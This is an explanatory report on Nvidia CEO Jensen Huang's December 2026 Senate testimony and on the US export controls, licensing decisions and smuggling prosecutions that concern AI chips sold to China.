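# The Senate Banking Committee's questioning of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang on China and chip export controls, December 2026

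## The hearing and the export rules behind it

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified under oath for roughly three hours before the United States Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. Nvidia designs the chips that most developers of artificial intelligence use to train and run their systems. Huang was the only witness at the hearing, titled *Protecting America's AI Advantage: Oversight of U.S. Export Controls*. Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, chaired it, and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts was the committee's senior Democrat. Huang had lost and regained his post in November. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, over possible shipments to China.

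Huang told Scott he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had never publicly acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), said it had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Senators of both parties questioned his truthfulness, and some wanted subpoenas for Nvidia's board. A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, as Mollman and Feldman reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

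### Why the Banking Committee held it

The Senate's standing rules put the Banking Committee in charge of export controls, which are US rules that forbid sending certain goods to certain countries or users without a government licence. The Export Control Reform Act, which became law in August 2018 as part of that year's defense bill, lets the Commerce Department list sensitive goods, require licences for them and prohibit unlicensed shipments. A Commerce office called the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. The committee therefore oversees BIS as well as questioning the companies it regulates. It has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

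In his opening statement, recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Scott complained about chip smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and "remote access workarounds". Smuggling chips to China was always a crime, but until two weeks before the hearing, renting them to Chinese companies over the internet did not count as an export under BIS's long-standing interpretation.

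### What the chips do

An AI model is, in practice, a very long list of numbers. To train one, a computer runs text or images through the model, measures how far off the output is, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats the process a huge number of times. Running the finished model takes the same kind of arithmetic, without the adjustments. Nearly all of this arithmetic is multiplication and addition, and most of the calculations do not depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that only a few companies in the world can manufacture such chips, which is why a government might hope to control them. A developer who cannot get them can still train models, but has to settle for smaller ones, wait longer, or use many more weaker chips.

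BIS has given military reasons from the start. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the present controls, the bureau pointed to China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to put civilian technology at the service of the armed forces. Its latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has a longer list of fears: models that help develop weapons of mass destruction or better conventional ones, cyber-espionage and sabotage, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation. (BIS now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", on the president's order.)

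These claims are about what the chips make possible. They do not show that any particular shipment reached a Chinese weapons laboratory. The same chip can train a model for cyber-attacks or choose which products an online shop displays, and inspecting a shipment does not show how the chips will be used. BIS therefore controls the chips mainly by how powerful they are and who gets them, with occasional exceptions for harmless uses. The 2026 rule on remote access, for instance, exempts the recommendation systems of online retailers and social media companies.

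### How a licence requirement works

An export licence is the government's permission for a shipment it would otherwise forbid. Before sending anything sensitive abroad, a seller has to find out what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Any one of these facts can be enough to require a licence.

BIS lists AI chips under entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, its catalogue of controlled goods, and computers that contain them under entry 4A090. A chip is therefore still controlled after it is built into a server, which matters here because Huang spoke of smuggled computers, not loose chips.

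The rules also depend on a chip's destination. China belongs to Country Group D:5, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes as the countries under a US arms embargo. Hong Kong counts as part of China, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. The controls still apply after a chip leaves American hands. If a dealer in Malaysia sends a controlled chip on to Shenzhen, that is a re-export, and the dealer needs an American licence even though no American takes part. The rules also cover chips made abroad with US technology, so being made in a Taiwanese factory does not exempt them.

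Since November 2023, a buyer has needed a licence if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips are going. The rule covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, for example. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration folded this requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that scheme, some exporters came to doubt that the headquarters requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement was older than the scheme and had stayed in force throughout.

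The last of the four is the end user, the person or organisation that uses the chip. BIS publishes an Entity List of companies and institutes that may not receive controlled American goods without a licence, and separate rules cover military users. The end user is the hardest to check because a chip may be sold several times after it leaves the manufacturer. Huang told the committee that knowing one's end users "is a real problem for the world, for us".

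Whether a chip that needs an export licence can be sold abroad depends on the policy BIS applies when it reviews the application. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant shows a good reason to grant it, while under "case-by-case review" the outcome is open. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved one group of chips, which includes Nvidia's H200, from the first policy to the second, but only for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, and on conditions. A company in Shanghai that wants H200s shipped from the United States therefore gets case-by-case review, but it faces a presumption of denial if it wants them shipped from a warehouse in Malaysia or wants them for its own data centre there. This difference is a little strange, though it has some logic, since American officials can count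 and test a shipment that starts in the United States. It also means that a chip's route can decide its legality as much as its destination does.

On 19 November 2026, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, where Megaspeed is based, and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. It described them as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt there if the exporter files reports. Before that, when Megaspeed was buying from Nvidia, a sale's location in Singapore did not by itself trigger a licence requirement. The sale's legality depended on who ultimately owned the buyer and where the seller knew the chips were going.

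"Knew" has a wider meaning here than in everyday speech. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, define knowledge to include an awareness that something is highly probable, and they allow officials to infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. A seller therefore cannot protect itself by declining to ask about a doubtful order. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, wondered aloud whether Huang was guilty of "willful blindness" or of incompetence, two explanations with very different legal consequences.

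### Diversion, smuggling and remote access

Diversion is the movement of legally sold goods to a buyer or country that the rules forbid. It can happen at many points in the supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who build them into servers, which go to data centres and to cloud companies that rent out computing power. Every sale can be lawful until someone ships the servers on to China. Smuggling is deliberate diversion, usually with false papers or a hidden buyer.

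Huang could therefore concede the smuggling and still insist that Nvidia had broken no law. Both can be true if the chips were diverted further down the supply chain and Nvidia neither knew about it nor ignored signs of it. Much of the senators' questioning was about whether Nvidia had known or had ignored such signs.

Remote access means using chips over the internet while they stay in another country. An engineer in Beijing can log in to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result. Providing computing power through the cloud was previously not subject to the export regulations. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces that position to a BIS opinion of January 2009, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. Under that position, a data centre could rent a Chinese customer chips that nobody could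 ship to that customer without a licence.

The rule of 19 November 2026 narrowed that gap. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the sender knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another D:5 country. It also covers later changes of use, so an operator that buys chips for local customers needs a licence if it later takes on a large Chinese one. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said that the rule was meant to bring remote access further into line with the controls on physical shipments, and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

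The legality of the older arrangements is still disputed. Morrison Foerster warn that BIS made "contestable assertions" when it issued the new rule about data centres that had served Chinese companies before the rule took effect. Scott spoke of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Many senators find this intolerable, but the people who rented out those chips did not necessarily break the law.

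### How the rules rate a chip

All of this applies only to chips above a certain strength, and the measure of strength is a number called total processing performance, or TPP. BIS adopted the present test in October 2023, in a second rule titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and restated it in full in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The formula is

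TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform at its theoretical best. Manufacturers count each such step as two operations, one multiplication and one addition, hence the 2. In practice one can take the speed from the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, and multiply it by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each of the numbers the chip is multiplying.

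TPP includes the bit length because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia rates its A100, a chip from 2020, at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit ones, and both give a TPP of 4,992. When the results differ, the highest one counts. Nvidia's data sheets often list a speed that the chip reaches only when it can skip zeros in the data ("sparsity"), which doubles the figure. The rule uses the speed without sparsity (the "dense" speed), so the 3,958 trillion that Nvidia advertises for the H200 becomes 1,979 trillion.

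| Chip | Trillion operations per second (dense) | Bit length | TPP | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 192 above the 4,800 line |
| H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 | 32 below the 2,400 line |
| H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 3.3 times the 4,800 line |

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most strictly controlled class, regardless of its other specifications. Between 2,400 and 4,800, its classification depends on its performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added density so that buyers could not get round the TPP limit by using more chips that were small but efficient. For the densest designs, the controls begin at a TPP of 1,600.

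Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 test came in, and kept it just under the limits. Its TPP is about one per cent short of 2,400. Chips below that level still face a density test, which starts at 3.2, and the H20, with a chip area of 814 square millimetres, comes out at 2.9. The government imposed a licence requirement on it anyway in April 2025. TPP measures arithmetic but not memory speed. When a model answers a question, the chip often spends more time fetching numbers than multiplying them, and the H20 can fetch about 4,000 gigabytes per second, not far behind the H200's 4,800. The H200's TPP is nearly seven times the H20's, but the real gap can be much smaller when running a finished model rather than training one.

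BIS also measures remote access in TPP. The November 2026 rule applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 758 H200s, whereas leading AI developers train on tens of thousands of chips or more.

The January 2026 rule on sales to China sets a much higher ceiling. A chip can qualify for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, but Nvidia's B200, from the following generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, which is over the limit.

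## How Washington came to approve some AI chip sales to China, 2022 to 2026

In January 2026, BIS set a TPP ceiling of 21,000 for chip sales to China, more than four times the threshold in its 2022 controls. The government had tightened the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025, and Nvidia twice designed weaker chips to stay within them. President Trump then reversed his own administration's ban on one of those chips and, a few months later, allowed sales of a much stronger one.

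### The first controls and the chips built to fit them

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China its two best data-centre chips, the A100 and the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned this into a general rule on 7 October. The rule covered only chips with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The second threshold mattered because thousands of chips train a large model together and constantly share their results. If the links are slow, the chips are idle much of the time.

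Nvidia kept its chips within the export limits by reducing how fast they exchanged data with one another, without reducing their computing speed. The A800, which went on sale in autumn 2022, was a version of the A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a version of the H100 slowed to the same data rate, followed in 2023. Both were legal to sell to China, and Chinese developers lost fairly little by using them. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 came close to the best American models of late 2024.

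In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped using link speed as a test and introduced the limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density that still apply. Nvidia's A800 and H800 exceeded the new limits. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had less than half the A800's TPP but kept very fast memory.

### The H20, banned and released

The H20 stayed legal for about a year and a half. On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence for this chip too, because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had built up stock for Chinese customers that it could not easily sell elsewhere, and warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion.

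Three months later, after Huang had met Trump, the administration changed its mind. Nvidia said on 14 July that officials had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology.

In August Trump set the price of approval at 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China. Its rival AMD would pay the same share of its revenue from China sales of a comparable chip, the MI308. Trump said he had asked Nvidia for 20 per cent and Huang had bargained him down. The American government does not normally charge for export licences, and its legal power to do so is doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.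 Export Controls and China*, a briefing for Congress, suggests that members may want to examine the legal authority for taking the money. It also reports a complaint from some former officials that Washington had always refused to bargain with Beijing over security controls and now seemed to be doing so.

H20 sales produced little revenue to share. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security holes in the H20, which Nvidia said did not exist. Chinese officials also discouraged companies there from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

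### The H200 decision

Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea that October. According to ABC News, he said afterwards that they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, but not Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States. Huang had lobbied for the change for months, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

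Lutnick's defence of the H20 was harder to apply to the H200, a far more powerful chip from Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, wrote to Lutnick the same month. Moolenaar (2025) praised Trump's aims for American AI but warned that China might get "potentially millions of chips" that were generations ahead of anything it could make itself. He asked to see the analysis behind the decision by 15 January 2026, the day the rule carrying out that decision took effect.

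The rule opened the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. The H200 fits within its limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, and AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, barely does. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. That should stop Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit the limits, as it designed the A800 and the H20 to fit earlier ones.

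The total computing power of a given chip that a company exports to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s at home, it could send 500,000 to China. The count starts at the chip's launch, so Nvidia could immediately count its American sales from 2024 and 2025. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make equal or better chips for American users.

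Under the screening conditions, the seller must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and describe how the buyer will guard them and vet its own customers. The seller must also give BIS a list of any intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's agreement to pass a model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

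Under these safeguards, a laboratory can establish quite reliably what a chip is, but it is harder to know what happens to the chip in a Chinese data centre, because the seller gets most of that information from the buyer. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it thinks fit, but American officials cannot inspect a site in China without the Chinese government's cooperation.

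The government collects the 25 per cent, which the rule does not mention, as a tariff. Because a tariff is a tax on imports, the chips must enter the United States before they can go to China, even though the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. The laboratory tests them in the United States, and customs collects the tariff. This route probably avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, which had raised doubts about the H20 deal.

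### What BIS approved

For most of 2026 the public did not know how many chips BIS had approved, since licence applications are normally confidential. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000.

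U.S. approvals covered 879,868 AI chips across 21 applications, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the following buyers, who account for about two-thirds of the chips.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
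|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |

BIS probably capped each purchase at 75,000 chips. That figure recurs often, and when sellers sought permission to send Alibaba 948,950 chips, BIS allowed 75,000.

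Critics first focused on the buyers. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Defense Department's 2026 list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. Together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 per cent. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. However, the Defense Department added some of the buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, and being listed does not in itself bar a company from buying American goods.

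Mast said Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that he suspects of being fronts for smugglers. Neither firm replied to CNBC's questions. Nvidia says its H200 shipments were legal and that BIS had authorised them.

Accounts also differ on how carefully BIS examined the applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up the approvals. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said the process had taken more than half a year and came with strict conditions, and BIS said that several agencies had taken part. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, thought BIS had shown restraint by approving only about one in four of the chips requested. That figure supports his point about quantity, but it doesn't show how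 many applications BIS rejected, and in at least Alibaba's case BIS reduced the order rather than rejecting it.

### What reached China

Chips approved by Washington also needed China's permission. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned clients in January that China might not welcome the chips, and for months it largely did not. On 14 July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

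Beijing eased its restrictions on H200 imports slightly in August. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 of the chips. The Chinese government was granting import licences case by case, much as Washington does for exports, but it required companies to keep most of their American-approved chips outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In practice, companies had to keep them in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

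Reuters reported that some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by November. That figure is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products that Nvidia said it had sold to China in the quarter to 25 October. Those sales would come to only $4,000 a chip if spread over 600,000 chips, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the chips as sales, it may have booked some in an earlier quarter, or the estimate may be too high.

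Nvidia announced those sales of licensed Hopper chips to China on a call with investors on 17 November. On the same call, Colette Kress, who was running the company between Huang's resignation and his return, said without giving a reason that it was no longer shipping the chips to China and had left them out of its forecast.

The January 2026 rule was still in force at the time of the December hearing, so BIS could keep approving H200 sales to China. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips remained off limits. Nvidia had announced no new shipments, and Beijing was still holding back large-scale imports. Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, wanted tighter limits than his party's president. In his opening statement, as transcribed by Hendrix, he said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut".

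### Warren's "nearly a million"

Warren said in her opening statement that Nvidia had "sold nearly a million advanced chips to China", some of them to Chinese military companies. Her office released the statement, and YubaNet's *Warren Opening Statement at Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026) reproduces it. She gave no source, but the closest published figure by far is the House committee's 879,868, and her mention of military companies echoes the committee's announcement.

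If she took her figure from these records, her sentence goes beyond them in two ways. First, the total includes at least 300,000 AMD chips, which leaves fewer than 580,000 for Nvidia. Second, it counts approvals rather than sales. BIS drew up the tables on 11 May 2026 and marked the entries "Approved, not shipped". They cover only H200s, MI325Xs and similar chips that BIS approved between December 2025 and May 2026.

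The number of Nvidia chips China has bought could still exceed Warren's figure, depending on which chips count as advanced. In 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia was about to deliver more than a million H20s to Chinese customers, which was legal at the time. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong also complicate the count, because under the export rules they have already arrived in China. Warren's figure is therefore wrong as a count of Nvidia's licensed H200 sales, but it is not an absurd guess at the scale of the company's business in China.

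### The case for selling

When the rule came out, Kessler argued in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". He meant roughly what Lutnick had meant by addiction. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and must rework them to run on chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. Few Chinese developers have much reason to do that work while they can buy Nvidia's chips. If they lose access, they will do it, and Huawei will gain the customers and experience it needs to compete, eventually outside China as well.

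The best evidence for this is Nvidia's loss of market share in China. Huang said in May 2025 that the company's share there had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years, and James describes Chinese-made chips taking over the market in 2026. The controls may not be the only cause, though. The Congressional Research Service points out that China was already pursuing self-reliance and limiting foreign firms as its own firms improved.

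The argument that selling chips would keep China dependent on Nvidia has a problem, which is that Beijing can restrict the purchases, and in 2026 it did. When Washington offered the H200, the Chinese government let in only a few. It could see as well as Lutnick that buying the chip might keep Chinese developers tied to Nvidia.

Supporters also say that Chinese revenue pays for the research that keeps Nvidia ahead. Huang told CNBC in 2025 that the Chinese market could be worth about $50 billion within a few years, but the licensed sales were far smaller. Rasgon called the H200 shipments "a rounding error" to reassure people about the security risk. If he is right, the shipments cannot have paid for much research either. Sales large enough to matter to Nvidia's budget would also send China far more computing power.

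### The case against

Opponents argue that China has plenty of engineers and electricity but not enough good chips. American and allied controls keep its factories from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, and since December 2024 the United States has also restricted the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Every H200 therefore fills a gap that China cannot quickly fill itself. Mast told a House hearing in January that if Nvidia's chips "were sold freely" to the Chinese Communist Party, it would probably overtake the United States. The expert witnesses did not think China was about to take the lead, but they too warned that more American chips would speed up its AI and military programmes, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

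Some of the best evidence comes from the Chinese side. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The applications that Mast published suggest that other Chinese companies also wanted American chips. Nvidia and AMD sought permission to send 3.4 million chips to China, and they would hardly have done so if companies there were content with Huawei's.

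The effect of a small number of chips is harder to judge. *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that even limited sales are dangerous. DeepSeek's V3 gives this some support, since a few thousand weakened chips were enough to train a very good model. By that standard, the 10,000 H200s that ByteDance received are a serious addition, though the leading American developers use more than that for a single large model. The 75,000 that BIS approved for ByteDance from Nvidia alone would have mattered much more.

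## What was known about chip smuggling before the hearing

Chinese buyers had been getting restricted Nvidia chips from smugglers for at least two years before BIS approved any H200 sales. In *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen said there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. Industry sources told him that large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024. The timing makes sense, since the October 2023 rules had just ended legal sales of the A800 and H800.

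Huang still told reporters in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). By December 2026, US prosecutors had brought several smuggling cases and won guilty pleas in at least two.

### How restricted chips reach China

A server maker that follows the rules will not sell to a Chinese customer without a licence, so smugglers usually order through a company in a third country that claims to be the end user. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two versions in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers. In the other, a working cloud company buys large numbers of chips directly from server builders or chipmakers and sends some on to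 China. The cloud company is probably harder to catch, because it has a real data centre to show visitors and a plausible reason to want thousands of chips.

The goods then pass through a transit country, most often Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand in the American cases. These countries have data centres, so a large order from one of them does not look odd. A shipping company may repack the servers or falsely describe them on the way. Chinese dealers have told journalists of shipments labelled as tea or toys.

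Some of this trade moves in small shipments. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, or roughly the price of one server.

Once the chips are in China, dealers can sell them fairly openly because Chinese law does not forbid it. CNAS researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, for $1.7 million, in about six months from July 2025. The chips were part of larger contracts with little-known suppliers, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. These purchases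 are more directly relevant to Washington's military concerns than most of the evidence, though 56 chips is a very small number.

Chip smuggling can yield large profits. One dealer's order was worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price and $103 million on the Chinese market, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power.

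Smugglers also have to get past inspections, because a manufacturer or a US official may ask to see the servers after they have gone to China. According to Allen, The Information reported in December 2024 that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines before an inspection. American prosecutors later described almost the same trick in their largest case.

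### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against three men tied to Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company in 1993 and was a director and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Each faced separate counts of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. The first count carries up to 20 years in prison and the other two up to five years each.

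The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through its Taiwan facilities to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. To get the orders past Super Micro's compliance staff, the defendants and Company-1 allegedly prepared documents naming Company-1 as the end user.

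Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that it could not have stored or used everything it ordered, and that "most" of the servers went to China. If they are right, the diverted servers were worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. The only firm figure prosecutors give is at least $510 million, for servers that went to China in about three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the diverted goods.

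The defendants allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working copies, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. Super Micro's auditors visited in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them between boxes and dummies. Warehouse surveillance cameras recorded them. Sun then lied to the Commerce officer about the missing servers, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The Information had described the serial-number trick a year before that inspection.

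Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to the three original charges and to conspiring to obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). His plea makes the account of the scheme much harder to dismiss but does not establish what Liaw knew or did. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026) and has left the company's board. His trial was due in November but will now reportedly start in March 2027. Chang has not appeared in court.

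Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. The company dismissed Sun, cut its ties with the other two, and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme and that it was helping investigators. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* that the company had broken export rules before, in a case involving Iran.

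In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that hid illegal server exports to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that the nine include a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees. The servers contained B300s, a Blackwell chip that BIS has never opened to case-by-case review for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. An accusation against one manager in Taiwan does not show what Nvidia's executives in California knew, but it makes it harder to assume that smuggling happens only after the chips have left the company's control.

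### Other prosecutions

On 1 October 2026 the Department of Justice announced another large case in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The man arrested, Greg Lui, owns EarthMade Computer, a small dealer near Los Angeles. Prosecutors say that in 2023 and 2024 he and others bought more than $300 million worth of restricted servers and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with papers that falsely stated who would use them. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months. In one deal Lui allegedly shipped 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and an associate later told a Malaysian official that they had gone on to a buyer in China. Lui is charged with conspiracy, smuggling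 and money laundering.

A March 2026 case concerns a failed purchase. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English tried to buy chips from a Californian hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. They allegedly ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained restricted chips, for about $170 million in the names of Thai companies. The Daily Signal reports that the deal had collapsed by February 2024 and that Nvidia and Super Micro had alerted the authorities. Officers arrested Zheng on 22 March, and a court held him without bail, according to NTD's *Chinese National and 2 US Citizens Charged* (2026). So the companies' checks sometimes work, at least against buyers without a convincing business.

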